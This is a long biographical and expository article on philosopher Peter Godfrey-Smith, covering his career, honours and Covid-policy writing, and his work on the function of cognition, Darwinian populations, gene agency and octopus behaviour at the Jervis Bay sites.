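# Peter Godfrey-Smith: Career, Books and Main Philosophical Positions

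## Education, university posts and honors

Peter Godfrey-Smith, born in Sydney in 1965, is a philosopher of biology and of mind. He is professor of history and philosophy of science at the University of Sydney, where he also took his first degree. He spent most of the years in between in the United States. Of his seven books, the four published from 1996 to 2014 are academic works on the function of minds, natural selection and the philosophy of science. The three published since 2016 are for general readers and cover octopuses, the evolution of animal minds and the place of humans on Earth. In debates about artificial intelligence, people cite him for doubting that present-day computers are good candidates for consciousness.

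Philosophy of biology is the study of biology's concepts and reasoning, including what natural selection is, what it means for a heart to have a function, and what counts as one organism. A creature has felt experience if there is something it feels like to be that creature. Godfrey-Smith mostly uses "consciousness" and "sentience" to mean the same thing. In Spiteri's *A Conversation with Peter Godfrey-Smith*, an October 2021 interview, he recalled that philosophers in his student days distinguished consciousness from qualia, the felt qualities of experience. Consciousness then meant something more sophisticated, such as awareness of one's own thoughts. The word now covers both, a usage he accepts but finds a little unhelpful. He takes the "something it feels like" formula from the American philosopher Thomas Nagel, and considers it a good first gesture at the problem but not one to rely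 on heavily.

### Sydney, San Diego and a year in a genetics laboratory

Godfrey-Smith enrolled in arts and law at the University of Sydney in 1983, half expecting to study English literature. The university had two philosophy departments, which had split in the 1970s and had almost nothing to do with each other. New students had to choose between them, even if they had never taken a philosophy class. Most chose General Philosophy, the larger and more left-wing department, which had grown out of protest against the Vietnam War and taught feminist philosophy and recent French thought. Godfrey-Smith chose Traditional and Modern Philosophy, partly because he had read Bertrand Russell and Douglas Hofstadter's *Gödel, Escher, Bach* at school and could tell that this department would build on them. Meeting the philosopher Kim Sterelny at the department's orientation desk also helped. Sterelny became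 his tutor, a friend and, much later, a co-author.

David Armstrong, a leading defender of the view that mental states are states of the brain, headed the department, and Michael Devitt also taught there. According to Godfrey-Smith, Armstrong, Devitt and Sterelny could all make undergraduates feel that the class might solve the problem if everyone worked at it for another couple of hours. Devitt also told him to read Saul Kripke's *Naming and Necessity*, one of the most admired philosophy books of the last century. Godfrey-Smith read it twice in a row while in bed with a fever and was amazed by it, though he now thinks it mostly takes wrong turns.

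His own interest was the philosophy of mind. The Harvard Crimson reported in 2006 that Fred Dretske's *Knowledge and the Flow of Information* had sparked this interest, and he told Spiteri that he was later "fairly obsessed" with Ruth Millikan's 1984 book *Language, Thought, and Other Biological Categories*. Dretske and Millikan were both working on intentionality, the capacity of a brain state to be about something, such as food or Paris. Dretske started from the information that one event carries about another, while Millikan started from evolution. She argued that what a thought is about depends on what the mechanisms that produce and use such thoughts did in the past that led natural selection to favour them. Godfrey-Smith's work therefore first drew on evolution to address a problem about minds. He published his first journal article, on whether the meanings of mental states help explain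 anything, in 1986, and took his BA in 1987 with first-class honours and the University Medal.

American visitors to Sydney, especially Stephen Stich, had encouraged Godfrey-Smith to think he could make a living at philosophy. For his doctorate, he chose the University of California, San Diego, over departments like Princeton's and Harvard's because its philosophers worked closely with cognitive science, and he wanted to do that kind of philosophy of mind. His adviser there was Philip Kitcher, a philosopher of science who had written a good deal about evolution.

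He also learned some biology at San Diego. He describes his education as backwards. This was partly because Sydney counted its two philosophy departments as separate subjects, which let him meet the breadth requirement by taking two kinds of philosophy. He finished his degree knowing very little science, so as a doctoral student he attended undergraduate courses on evolution, animal behaviour and neuroscience, and learned some mathematics by attending lectures unofficially.

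Kitcher then arranged for Godfrey-Smith to spend 1990–91, the last year of his doctorate, in Richard Lewontin's laboratory at Harvard. Lewontin was one of the major evolutionary geneticists of the later twentieth century, and for decades he let philosophers spend time in his lab because he liked arguing with them. Godfrey-Smith best remembers an introductory statistics course at 8:30 in the morning, where Lewontin taught the standard tests and also raised the question of how anyone can draw conclusions about the unobserved part of the world from a small sample of it. The two also wrote a paper, "The Dimensions of Selection", published in 1993.

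His 1991 dissertation, "Teleonomy and the Philosophy of Mind", was still in the philosophy of mind. Biologists use "teleonomy" to mean the apparent purposefulness of living things, understood as a product of evolution rather than of a designer. Explaining thought in terms of biological function requires an account of biological function, and by 1991 he had the training to work on that for its own sake. His 1994 article "A Modern History Theory of Functions", since reprinted in four anthologies, ties a trait's function to the effects that led natural selection to maintain the trait in the recent past.

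### Posts and students

Godfrey-Smith had meant to go home to Australia, but he did not get the job he applied for there. He went to Stanford instead, expecting to stay in America for perhaps three years, and stayed for about 28, with many trips back. The dates and ranks below come from his *Curriculum Vitae* (2026).

Godfrey-Smith was assistant professor of philosophy at Stanford from 1991 to 1998 and associate professor from 1998 to 2003. He fully became a philosopher of biology there, which he told Spiteri was due to the job Stanford had hired him to do, his year with Lewontin and his time with Kitcher. He began to study evolutionary theory in its own terms and started a long collaboration with Ben Kerr, then a graduate student in biology and now at the University of Washington. Their papers deal with the mathematics of selection in structured populations, altruism, and what it means to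 say that selection acts on groups. By his own account, he had little to say about consciousness for years.

From 2003 to 2005 he held two half-time posts, as professor in the Research School of Social Sciences at the Australian National University and as visiting professor at Harvard. He was professor of philosophy at Harvard from 2006 to 2011. When he joined full-time, the Harvard logician Warren Goldfarb told The Harvard Crimson that he was "the leading philosopher of biology of his generation". Goldfarb was welcoming a new colleague and so was not a neutral judge, but the prizes Godfrey-Smith later won suggest that the field broadly agreed.

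In 2011 he moved to the Graduate Center of the City University of New York as Distinguished Professor of Philosophy, and stayed until 2017. In 2015 and 2016 he also held a half-time professorship in history and philosophy of science at the University of Sydney, which became full-time in 2017 and is his present post. He had bought a small flat near a marine reserve in Sydney, and on trips home he began snorkelling and then scuba diving there. The behaviour of the cuttlefish and octopuses he got to know brought him back to the philosophy of mind, this time to felt experience. He published his first field observations of octopuses in 2010, while still at Harvard.

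Several of Godfrey-Smith's doctoral students now hold posts in the philosophy of science and of mind. Michael Weisberg is a professor at the University of Pennsylvania. Arnon Levy is at the Hebrew University and edited *The Scientific Imagination* (2019), a collection on models and fictions in science, with Godfrey-Smith. Derek Skillings teaches at the University of North Carolina at Greensboro and Phoebe Friesen at McGill. Henry Shevlin is at Cambridge and Google DeepMind. Godfrey-Smith also served on the dissertation committees of Rosa Cao of Stanford and Walter Veit of Reading.

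### Prizes and lectures

Godfrey-Smith won his first big prize, the £10,000 Lakatos Award for an outstanding contribution to the philosophy of science, for *Darwinian Populations and Natural Selection* (2009). In its announcement, *2010 Lakatos Award* (2011), the London School of Economics singled out the book's central idea, the "Darwinian population", a collection of things that can change by natural selection. Some sources date the award 2010 and others 2011. It is the award for 2010, and he gave the prize lecture in London on 2 June 2011.

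Godfrey-Smith received the History and Philosophy of Science Medal of the Royal Society of New South Wales. The society's *History and Philosophy of Science Award* lists him as the 2017 medallist, though the ceremony took place in May 2018. The citation, printed in the University of Sydney's *Professor Peter Godfrey-Smith awarded medal from the Royal Society of NSW* (2018), credits him with "seminal contributions" to evolutionary theory and to the philosophy of mind, particularly on animal cognition and the origins of subjective experience. He became a fellow of the society in 2019.

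Two further honors came from the American Philosophical Society, a learned society separate from the American Philosophical Association, the professional body for philosophers. In November 2019 the Society gave him the Patrick Suppes Prize for *Other Minds* (2016). In years when the prize is for philosophy of science, it goes to an outstanding book from the preceding six years. In *2019 Patrick Suppes Prize*, the Society praised him for helping to build the current picture of octopuses and cuttlefish, partly through his own observations at an octopus site off the Australian coast, as well as reporting the findings of animal behaviour researchers. In 2022 the Society elected him an international member in its humanities class.

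The Jean Nicod Prize, also in 2022, is a Paris award for philosophers of mind and philosophically minded cognitive scientists, and the winner gives a course of lectures. The Institut Jean Nicod's *Conférences et Prix Jean-Nicod 2022* has abstracts for all four of his, delivered between 7 and 16 June. They set out an evolutionary account of how subjective experience could have arisen in animals, then take up objections and rival theories. He has given a named lecture or series every year since:

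| Year | Lecture or series | Title |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | Jean Nicod Lectures, Paris | The Evolution of Experience |
| 2022 | Dyason Lecture, Sydney | The Evolution of Sentience |
| 2023 | Whitehead Lectures, Harvard | Limits of Sentience, Boundaries of Consideration |
| 2024 | Kant Lectures, Stanford | Mind Around Us |
| 2025 | Royce Lectures, Brown | Life and Mind |
| 2025 | Sir Karl Popper Memorial Lecture | Tolerance and Freedom of Expression |
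| 2025 | Basser Memorial Lecture, Monash | Evolution and Animal Minds |

Most of these lectures concern how simple a system can be and still have a mind. In the abstract for Harvard University's *Whitehead Lectures* he asked whether the case for sentience in many more animals might extend to plants, to all life or to computer systems. At Stanford the next year he turned to the most minimal forms of cognition and sentience, including cognition in organisms without nervous systems. The Popper lecture is an exception and belongs with a smaller body of political writing, which includes a 2019 paper with Kerr on tolerance.

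### Covid and longtermism

Godfrey-Smith's most disputed political writing concerns the pandemic. In August 2020 he and the economist Gigi Foster published an article against lockdowns in the *Australian Financial Review*. He then posted successive versions of a long essay online. The final version, *Covid heterodoxy in three layers* (2021), appeared in a 2022 issue of the *Monash Bioethics Review*. In it he writes from what he calls the centre-left and accepts mainstream figures for an infected person's risk of death, which first passes one in a thousand at about age 40 to 44 and reaches about one in ten in the eighties.

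He orders the three layers of argument from the least to the most contentious, as he judges their premises. The first weighs harms. Governments planned around worst cases for the virus, but he argues that they made optimistic assumptions about closing schools and businesses for months, and should have considered the worst case there too. The second layer is about basic liberties and policing, and the third is about the stages of a life and the duty not to narrow young people's options. His point about worst cases seems right whatever one thinks of lockdowns, but his evidence that lockdowns failed is weaker. He relies on a comparison of 160 countries that found no link between strict rules and death rates. Governments often tightened the rules because deaths were rising, which makes it hard to separate the effect of the rules on deaths from the effect of deaths on the rules. He does grant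 that lockdowns worked for a time in New Zealand and Australia, where infections were low and borders were tightly controlled.

In August 2021, the theoretical biologist Erol Akçay published a rebuttal of the online version of Godfrey-Smith's essay, and Godfrey-Smith answered that month in *Reply to Akçay* (2021). Akçay objected that "lockdown" covers measures too varied to judge as one policy. Godfrey-Smith replied that he had considered school closures, policing and business closures separately, and the essay does so. Akçay also thought Godfrey-Smith was wrong to assume that young people would have lived more or less normally without the rules. Godfrey-Smith denied assuming this. He said voluntary caution would have left people far freer than the rule then in force in Sydney, which allowed people living alone to name only one visitor.

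Godfrey-Smith also partly agreed with the Great Barrington Declaration, a position that was harder to defend. This 2020 statement called for "focused protection" of the old and ill while everyone else lived more normally. Akçay said that it contained no workable plan. Godfrey-Smith conceded that he knew of no detailed one, but defended the declaration as an outline for local experts to fill in. That is a large gap, because the proposal depends on being able to shield the vulnerable while the virus spreads around them. Other philosophers were friendlier to his essay. Van Basshuysen and White, who had also written about the damage lockdowns did, called his account of the costs "compelling". In a later talk, *Climatic and Other Catastrophes* (2023), he added that the handling of the debate over whether the virus had escaped from a laboratory gave people reason to trust science less.

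In November 2022 he published *Is longtermism such a big deal?* in *Foreign Policy*. The article examines longtermism, the view that improving the very long-run future is a key moral priority of our time, through William MacAskill's book *What We Owe the Future*, which Elon Musk had endorsed. He asks whether the view is as revolutionary as its following in the tech industry suggests. He had himself insisted in the Covid paper that being hard to predict does not make harms years away any smaller, though he was thinking of a thirteen-year-old's lost schooling and its effects a decade later.

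## Early books: what minds are for and how natural selection works

### The environmental complexity thesis

The central claim of Godfrey-Smith's *Complexity and the Function of Mind in Nature* (1996), which he calls the environmental complexity thesis, is that the function of cognition is to help an organism deal with a complex environment. Cognition here means a basic set of mental abilities, roughly perceiving, remembering and using both to choose what to do. Its "function" is the benefit that explains why organisms have it. As Times Higher Education's *Minds, for the use of* noted, the thesis leaves open how cognition works, so people can accept it whether or not they think brains manipulate symbols.

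In the book, "complexity" means variety. An environment is complex if it can be in many different states, and behaviour is complex if an organism can do many different things. The thesis explains variety inside the organism by variety outside it, and Godfrey-Smith calls this kind of explanation externalist. Bedau (1996), in *The Extent to which Organisms Construct their Environments*, set out the alternatives. Internalist explanations explain one feature of an organism by its other features, and constructivist explanations explain features of the environment by what organisms do to it. Most real explanations mix these types, so the labels indicate which one is emphasised.

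Godfrey-Smith found versions of the idea in Herbert Spencer and John Dewey, which he admits is "not an obvious combination". Spencer, a Victorian who believed in free markets and laws of progress, traced the growth of mind partly to astronomical rhythms that made life more complicated. Dewey, an American liberal, thought that guarantees of progress distracted people from improving things themselves. Godfrey-Smith nevertheless places the thesis near the center of Dewey's theory of knowledge. The main difference is that Spencer thought intelligence deals with complexity mostly by adjusting the organism to its surroundings, while Dewey thought it also changes the surroundings.

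Variety in the environment is not enough to make flexible behaviour worthwhile, as an invented example shows. Suppose the world is in state 1 with probability 0.8 and otherwise in state 2. Each state calls for a different response, and in either state a correct response scores 1 and a wrong one scores 0. An organism that always makes the response for state 1 averages 0.8. One that follows a cue that is right 70% of the time averages 0.7, so it would do better to ignore the cue. If the cue is right 90% of the time, the organism averages 0.9 and does better by being flexible. With these scores, following the cue is worthwhile only if the cue is right more often than the more common state occurs. If the two states are equally likely, any cue that is right more than half the time is worth following.

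The value of a correct response also matters. If a correct response in state 2 is worth 4, either fixed response yields 0.8, while following the 70% cue yields 1.12. Cognition is therefore favoured when things that matter to the organism vary and are dependably linked to what it can sense.

In *Environmental complexity and regularity shape the evolution of cognition* (2024), Turner, Morgan and Griffiths worked out a fuller version of this trade-off that also counts the resources an organism spends on its sense organs. Their example is a jellyfish that can either swim hard all the time, in case a predator is near, or save energy and flee when something touches it. They measure complexity by how similar the losses from the two possible mistakes are, with each loss weighted by how often the mistake could arise. On that measure, the earlier example scores 0.25 out of 1 with equal payoffs and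 1 with the higher stakes.

They found that complexity does widen the conditions under which using information is beneficial. But it can also be beneficial in fairly regular environments, provided that the organism is suitably biased. Suppose the 70% cue comes in different strengths, as touch does for the jellyfish. An organism that abandoned its usual response only when it had very strong evidence of state 2 would get about 0.82, slightly more than the 0.8 from ignoring the cue. The upkeep of the sense organ could easily cancel this small gain. A blowfly's retina, for example, uses 8% of the fly's energy.

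### Objections, and a second look in 2017

The book quickly attracted a good deal of criticism. In *Publications*, Godfrey-Smith lists replies to four critics in *Adaptive Behavior* in 1996, further replies in *Metascience* in 1997, and an exchange with the philosophers Elliott Sober, Kim Sterelny and Karen Neander in *Biology and Philosophy* the same year.

Bedau objected that the book neglects other organisms. Godfrey-Smith counts an organism as constructing its environment only if it changes the intrinsic properties of things outside it, so walking somewhere else does not qualify. Bedau accepted this definition but showed that very simple behaviour can satisfy it. In his example, creatures on a grid with fixed food can only move and eat, and cannot sense one another. No two can occupy the same square, so when one moves, it changes which squares its neighbours can reach. The neighbours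 then move differently, which changes the first creature's own situation. In the book's model of flexible behaviour, however, each organism faces a fixed environment alone.

This seems right, and it matters more for animals with rivals and predators than for creatures on a grid. Sterelny, whose 1997 commentary was titled "Where Does Thinking Come From?", stressed in his later book *Thought in a Hostile World* (2003) that other animals hide, bluff and deceive. They add to the variety an animal has to deal with and make the cues it would use to do so less reliable. The environmental complexity thesis can accommodate this, since a rival is part of the environment. But if minds create much of the complexity they exist to handle, the environment is no longer an independent cause, and the explanation becomes less externalist than Godfrey-Smith's book suggests.

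Another worry is that the claim about function may be too broad. An immune system also deals flexibly with a varied world, but few people would call it a mind. One response is to accept that the claim applies broadly. In *Environmental complexity, adaptability and bacterial cognition* (2017), Lyon applied the thesis to bacteria. Microbiologists already treat the number of signalling proteins in a genome as a sign of how complex the organism's surroundings are. Lyon counted this as evidence for the thesis, but warned that the number is not always a good guide to complex behaviour.

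Grove (2017) applied it at the other end of the scale, to human evolution. Brains tripled in size while bodies roughly doubled in weight, which suggests that our ancestors came to reproduce much more slowly. But standard theory predicts that fast-living species should do best in changeable environments. Grove proposes that flexible behaviour, visible in an increasingly complex material culture, let slow breeders cope with change.

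Fred Keijzer and Argyris Arnellos made the most awkward objection in that round of papers. They think the thesis may be poorly suited to explaining how animals first came to have bodies that can sense and act. A body made of many cells has to coordinate itself before it can chase or flee from anything, and the basic equipment for sensing and acting may have evolved to handle that internal complexity. Godfrey-Smith looked back at his book and discussed all these papers in *Complexity revisited* (2017). He was already open to the idea that nervous systems have an internal role. In 2015 he co-wrote a paper on early nervous systems with Keijzer and the biologist Gáspár Jékely, and in 2016 he argued that nervous systems also help to make an animal the kind of individual it is. If Keijzer and Arnellos are right, the 1996 thesis is a better account of why cognition grew than of how its machinery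 began.

### Natural selection as a matter of degree

*Darwinian Populations and Natural Selection* (2009), for which Godfrey-Smith won the Lakatos Award, starts from a recipe that Lewontin published in 1970. Evolution by natural selection occurs when the members of a population vary, the variation affects how many offspring they have, and offspring resemble their parents. This is nearly right, but it misses some cases. If two kinds of bacteria leave the same number of offspring but one kind does so sooner, the faster kind will spread. Godfrey-Smith concludes that no recipe can be both simple and literally true of every case. He treats Lewontin's as a model of a clear case and asks how closely other cases resemble it.

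Any collection that meets the basic conditions counts as a Darwinian population. Burian, in *Darwinian Populations and Natural Selection*, a review of the book, pointed out that populations come first in this scheme, and a Darwinian individual is any member of one. Some of these populations can produce eyes and wings, while others can hardly change. Godfrey-Smith calls the productive ones paradigm cases and proposes a list of features that separate them from marginal ones. Features B, G and I in the table apply to things made of living parts.

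| Symbol | Feature | What tends to happen when it is low |
|---|---|---|
| H | Fidelity of inheritance | Errors destroy adaptations faster than selection builds them |
| V | Supply of variation | Selection has little to work on |
| α | Competition, so that one member's success reduces the others' | The collection is barely one population |
| C | Smoothness: similar forms do about equally well | The population gets stuck on poor designs |
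| S | Dependence of success on intrinsic traits | Luck or location decides who reproduces |
| B | Bottleneck: a new individual starts very small, ideally as one cell | A mutation may affect only part of the new individual |
| G | Germ line: only specialised parts found the next generation | Many parts can reproduce on their own account |
| I | Integration of the parts | The whole is closer to a crowd than to an organism |

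Godfrey-Smith admits that nobody can measure most of these precisely. He suggests imagining a score from zero to one on each and seeing which cases end up near each other. Humans score high on B, G and I because we begin as one cell, set aside a germ line early and cannot survive being divided. An oak also begins as a single cell, but plants do not set aside a germ line early, so a mutation in a growing branch can end up in that branch's acorns. An aspen grove is harder to place because new trunks come up from shared roots without passing through a single cell, and there is no sharp answer to whether a new trunk is an offspring or more of the same plant. A buffalo herd that splits in two is at best a marginal case of reproduction.

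The cells inside one body show why S matters. They vary through mutation, they divide, and daughter cells resemble their parents, so they meet Lewontin's conditions. But whether a cell has descendants in the next generation of organisms depends largely on where it was in the embryo, so a liver cell has none even if it carries a beneficial mutation. Godfrey-Smith says that the evolution of many-celled bodies partly "de-Darwinized" the cells, whose single-celled ancestors had competed freely. In cancer, cells partly return to competing with each other.

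Dennett, Sterelny and Queller each reviewed *Darwinian Populations and Natural Selection* in 2011, and all three welcomed its view that populations can be Darwinian to different degrees. Godfrey-Smith replied in "Agents and Acacias". The acacias in the title come from an example of Sterelny's. Some acacia trees grow hollow structures that house ants, and the ants guard the tree against animals that would eat it. Selection has plainly shaped this arrangement, yet the trees and ants reproduce separately, and one ant colony may drive another out of the same tree. Sterelny used the example to argue that an impressive adaptation can belong to something that scores badly on Godfrey-Smith's scales.

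Godfrey-Smith responded by adding a distinction to the theory. A direct explanation of an adaptation follows one population as selection changes it. A co-evolutionary explanation follows two or more populations, each part of the other's environment, and explains the combination by what each contributes. So the ant-tree pair is adapted but is not itself selected, since it does not reproduce. He added that some partners barely cooperate. For example, one species of ant prunes nearly all of its tree's buds, which effectively sterilises the tree. This is a good reply, though in making it he concedes that we cannot find all the interesting adaptation from the scores of a single population.

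Sterelny also doubted S. Some early beavers presumably had more surviving young because they lived in deeper, safer lodges, and living in a good lodge is not an intrinsic trait of a beaver. Nor, perhaps, is the ability to perform a courtship dance in which each bird's step prompts its partner's next one. Godfrey-Smith answered the bird example as he had the ants, saying that the dance belongs to neither bird and that evolution produced a pair of interlocking habits. A similar answer may work for beavers if they inherit a disposition to build. But Sterelny's own suggestion looks simpler. He proposed that what matters is whether parents and offspring resemble each other because of something in them, rather than because of where they live.

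### The case against treating genes as agents

Richard Dawkins, the biologist who wrote *The Selfish Gene*, describes evolution as a contest between replicators. These are things, such as genes, that copy themselves very accurately and persist through their copies after the bodies carrying them die. On this view, it is natural to ask what a gene is trying to achieve. Godfrey-Smith opposes both describing evolution as a contest between replicators and treating genes as if they had goals.

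He argues that evolution does not need replicators. Average height can increase even if no two people ever have exactly the same height, as long as children resemble their parents more than they resemble other people. He also argues that genes are not very good Darwinian individuals. In bacteria, genes have fairly clear boundaries but succeed or fail together. In animals and plants, the shuffling of chromosomes during reproduction lets them succeed or fail separately but also cuts across their boundaries. The exceptions are genes that bias inheritance in their own favor, for instance by getting into more than half of an animal's sperm.

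His objection to explaining evolution in terms of agents is partly psychological. People find stories about small hidden beings with plans very attractive, and he groups selfish genes with demons and Freud's ego and id. He borrows Richard Francis's term "Darwinian paranoia" for the habit of seeing reasons, plots and strategies behind every evolutionary outcome. He doesn't object to the idea of adaptation, or to asking what would happen to a new mutation in a given population, but he rejects the idea that there must ultimately be someone or something that benefits.

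The American philosopher Daniel Dennett called the book the best and most thought-provoking work in the philosophy of biology he had read in a long time, but he rejected its criticism of agent-talk. He had expected it to list biologists whom agent-talk had led astray, and it listed none. He also pointed out that Godfrey-Smith used such talk, in phrases about groups "dealing with" a problem. Godfrey-Smith conceded that some of the phrases were agent-talk. He said that if agent-talk is only a rule of thumb, it can be judged only by its record, which would require comparing its results with those of other methods. He admitted that he had not done this.

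But he did give a case in which it misleads, taken from a 2009 paper by Jeff Fletcher and Michael Doebeli. Some microbes carry a gene A and others a gene B, and each gene makes its carrier release a chemical that helps the microbe it meets but lowers the carrier's own fitness. Carrying both genes is fatal. Suppose that A-carriers meet only B-carriers and vice versa, while microbes with neither gene meet only each other. If releasing the chemical lowers fitness by 1 and receiving it raises fitness by 3, each producer gains 2 and each non-producer gains nothing. Both genes spread, although no carrier ever helps another carrier of the same gene. Anyone looking for a selfish gene that benefits from the help its own copies give would not find one, and might wrongly predict that the helping would die out. A defender of agent-talk can call this reciprocity, since A and B each benefit from the other.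 Godfrey-Smith accepts that description but says it describes ordinary selection and adds no hidden agent. The example shows that agent-talk is dispensable and could mislead, but not that it often does.

Dennett's other objection was about information. Suppose a computer reads two people's genomes and shuffles them as sexual reproduction would, and a laboratory builds the resulting DNA and puts it in an egg. The two people are surely the child's parents, and Dennett took this as near proof that ordinary reproduction consists in sending information. Godfrey-Smith agreed that they are parents, and counted the egg donor as one too. But a computer could also blend scans of two faces and build a robot with the blended face, and nobody would infer that faces are made of information. Genes do carry information in the weak sense in which clouds carry information about rain. A stronger sense requires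 something that reads the message, and it is hard to say what the reader is when the message passes from one generation to the next. Godfrey-Smith's argument is stronger, because a computer's ability to do a job does not show that the job is computation.

The evolutionary biologist David Queller defended agent-talk as a working tool. For example, selection would not favour a gene that gives a full sibling one extra offspring but deprives a half-sibling of three. Full siblings share half their genes by descent and half-siblings a quarter, so the gain is 0.5 and the loss is 0.75. A full genetic model would take much longer to reach this answer. Queller also argued that strategic thinking is sometimes safer when applied to genes than to whole organisms. Two copies of the sickle-cell gene cause disease, one copy protects against malaria without causing the disease, and no copies leave a person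 vulnerable to malaria. It is hard to say what selection is maximising in individual people here, but the case is easy to understand from each gene's side, because each version does well when paired with the other and badly when paired with itself.

Queller then applied the book's own scales to genes. Genes score very high on fidelity, they vary and compete, and differences between them affect reproduction. If each position in the genome counts as a separate population, the members are easy enough to count. He also thought it inconsistent to accept cheating genes as Darwinian individuals but reject the rest, since cheats have the same blurred boundaries and the same dependence on the cell's machinery. This objection is strong, but one difference still favours Godfrey-Smith's view. A cheat beats its rival inside the same body, while an ordinary gene usually does well only because the body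 does.

In his reply, Godfrey-Smith rejected Queller's suggestion that Dawkins could treat organisms as loose replicators. He argued that this works for organisms that reproduce alone, but that a child of two different parents is not a copy of either. Sterelny thought replicators mattered because complex adaptations need very faithful inheritance, and every workable way of getting it seems to depend on copying, directly or through abilities that copying made possible. This is compatible with Godfrey-Smith's argument, which concerns what evolution requires in principle.

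Many biologists have continued to talk about agents. Gardner (2019), reviewing the philosopher Samir Okasha's work on agency, insisted that a scientific concept is justified by its usefulness, which in this case means whether thinking about agents helps biologists produce testable hypotheses. Godfrey-Smith had said that a purely practical defence would need this kind of assessment.

### Two textbooks

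*Theory and Reality* (2003, second edition 2021) introduces the philosophy of science, and *Philosophy of Biology* (2014) introduces his own field. In the first, and in papers from the same years, he doubts simple induction, the step from "every case so far" to "every case", because accumulating cases is not enough by itself. He separates two better-founded ways of reasoning that simple induction conflates. A statistician relies on a large random sample, as in Lewontin's classes, and the things sampled need not form a natural kind. A chemist may learn a substance's melting point from one pure specimen, because there is reason to think all specimens share a structure. Godfrey-Smith similarly questions Occam's razor, the advice to prefer the simpler theory, because it is not obvious why a simpler theory should be more likely to be true. In *The Nature of Philosophy and the Philosophy of Nature*,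 Lewens called the biology book excellent but disputed some of its history. Godfrey-Smith implies that Darwin's case for natural selection suffered because he did not know that inheritance works through separate units, now called genes. Lewens thinks Darwin's real handicap was that he could not reason about populations in numbers.

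## Books on animal minds: octopuses, early animals and life on Earth

### Cabbage Tree Bay and *Other Minds*

Godfrey-Smith took up diving in Cabbage Tree Bay, a marine reserve at Manly in Sydney. Fishing had emptied the bay when he was a child, but the animals have come back since it became a reserve in about 2003. He told Spiteri that for a time he visited individual giant cuttlefish week after week and tried to work out which was which. He had no philosophical purpose in doing this, but watching cuttlefish and octopuses, which are molluscs like oysters and clams, made him ask what was going on inside them and how anyone could know.

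Godfrey-Smith first planned *Other Minds* (2016) as a book of photographs. Its argument depends on how long ago humans and octopuses diverged. Their last common ancestor lived roughly 570 to 600 million years ago and was probably something like a small worm. Most animals that people readily credit with minds, such as dogs and crows, are vertebrates like us, but octopuses evolved large nervous systems separately. They have about 500 million neurons, more than half of them in the arms. He concludes that complex minds evolved at least twice, and that an octopus is probably as close as we will come to meeting an intelligent alien.

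If octopuses feel anything, then either the wormlike ancestor already had some trace of experience or experience arose more than once. In a 2017 conference talk, *Animal Evolution and Subjective Experience*, he asked whether each feature that seems to matter to experience arose once or many times, and whether these features occur together or separately.

In *Other Minds*, Godfrey-Smith also considers why most octopuses die within a year or two, even though they have large brains, which take a lot of energy to build and run. He explains this with the standard evolutionary theory of ageing. An animal with no shell or bones is likely to be eaten before long. Selection therefore does little to remove mutations that cause harm only late in life, and it favours breeding early even if the body breaks down later.

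### The octopus sites in Jervis Bay

Octopuses usually avoid one another, and may fight or even eat each other when they meet. In 2009 a diver, Matthew Lawrence, found a patch of seabed in Jervis Bay, south of Sydney, where several lived side by side. He described it on a website for cephalopod enthusiasts, and Godfrey-Smith got in touch. The two published their first report in 2012. Godfrey-Smith explained their hypothesis in *14. Octopolis*, a post on his blog Giant Cuttlefish. A single hard object, apparently a piece of heavily encrusted metal, gave one octopus a safe den on a sandy bottom. That octopus and its successors brought scallops home to eat. The shells piled up and allowed more octopuses to dig dens, and the newcomers brought in more scallops.

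The marine biologist David Scheel joined them for a fuller study of the site, which lies 17 metres down. *Octopus tetricus (Mollusca: Cephalopoda) as an ecosystem engineer* (Scheel, Godfrey-Smith and Lawrence, 2014) reports octopus counts from 13 visits. Numbers rose in summer and fell in winter, with no trend over the years. Hermit crabs were about ten times as dense on the shells as on the surrounding sediment, and the team identified at least 22 species of fish. Growth was limited because live scallops were less than half as common three metres from the shell bed as 20 metres away, and sharks that came for the fish kept the octopuses in their dens.

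Divers saw at most 16 octopuses there. According to UIC Today's *New evidence suggests that octopuses aren’t loners*, researchers first wondered whether such a settlement needed a human-made object at its center. The discovery of a second site a few hundred metres away made that unlikely. In *A second site occupied by Octopus tetricus at high densities*, Scheel, Chancellor and colleagues (2017) found 10 to 15 octopuses around a natural rock outcrop at this second site on eight different days.

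Newspapers then reported that octopuses were building underwater cities. In *Octopus engineering, intentional and inadvertent*, Scheel, Godfrey-Smith and colleagues (2017) rejected this and tried to distinguish what the animals intend from the unintended results of their behaviour. They count behaviour as intentional if the animal adjusts it to feedback and stops when it has achieved the outcome. A greylag goose rolling an egg back to its nest fails this test, because it completes the movement even if someone takes the egg away. An octopus probably passes when it clears its den, or when it fetches a piece of sponge and pulls it over the entrance. The shell bed as a whole is unintended, because each octopus carries scallops home to avoid the danger of eating in the open, and there is no sign that they cooperate.

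In *Signal Use by Octopuses in Agonistic Interactions* (2016), Scheel, Godfrey-Smith and Lawrence reported 186 octopus interactions, comprising over 500 actions, from more than 52 hours of video. The University of Sydney's *Octopuses shed their asocial reputation* (2016) reports that when a dark octopus approached another dark one, they were more likely to grapple. A pale octopus more often retreated from a dark one, and a dark octopus more often stood its ground when a pale one approached. Some also stood tall on high ground with the body raised above the eyes. The researchers concluded that colour signals how aggressive an octopus is. This fits the data, but nobody changed an octopus's colour to see how others would react, so the octopuses may have been responding partly to something else, such as posture. Both sexes took part, but whether the displays were part of a mating system was still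 unknown, according to a Live Science article reprinted by Scientific American (2016).

### Do octopuses throw things at each other?

Octopuses at the site throw shells, silt and algae. An octopus gathers the material in its arms, brings its siphon under the web between them, and releases the material with a jet of water. For *In the line of fire* (2022), Godfrey-Smith, Scheel and colleagues analysed 21 hours and 7 minutes of video from January 2015, when about ten octopuses were present. They counted 1,543 interactions and 102 throws. Just over half the throws came within two minutes of an interaction with another octopus, and most of the rest came while an octopus was cleaning its den. Seventeen throws hit another octopus.

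A hit might be an accident, so the team asked whether throws that hit differed in other ways from throws that missed.

| Kind of throw | Throws | Hits on another octopus |
|---|---|---|
| Between the two front arms, the usual way | 84 | 11 (13%) |
| From another arm position | 14 | 6 (43%) |
| High vigour | 19 | 7 (37%) |
| Medium vigour | 34 | 6 (18%) |
| Low vigour | 48 | 4 (8%) |
| Mainly silt, around an interaction | 19 | 8 (42%) |
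| Mainly shells, around an interaction | 16 | 4 (25%) |

The arm positions are the best evidence of aiming, because the choice of arms changes the direction of the throw. Vigorous throws may hit more often just because they travel further, and the difference between silt and shells was not statistically significant. The team also considered that an octopus might just be clearing its den while watching a neighbour, and so happen to be facing it. They argued that this would not explain the unusual arm positions or why octopuses prefer silt during interactions.

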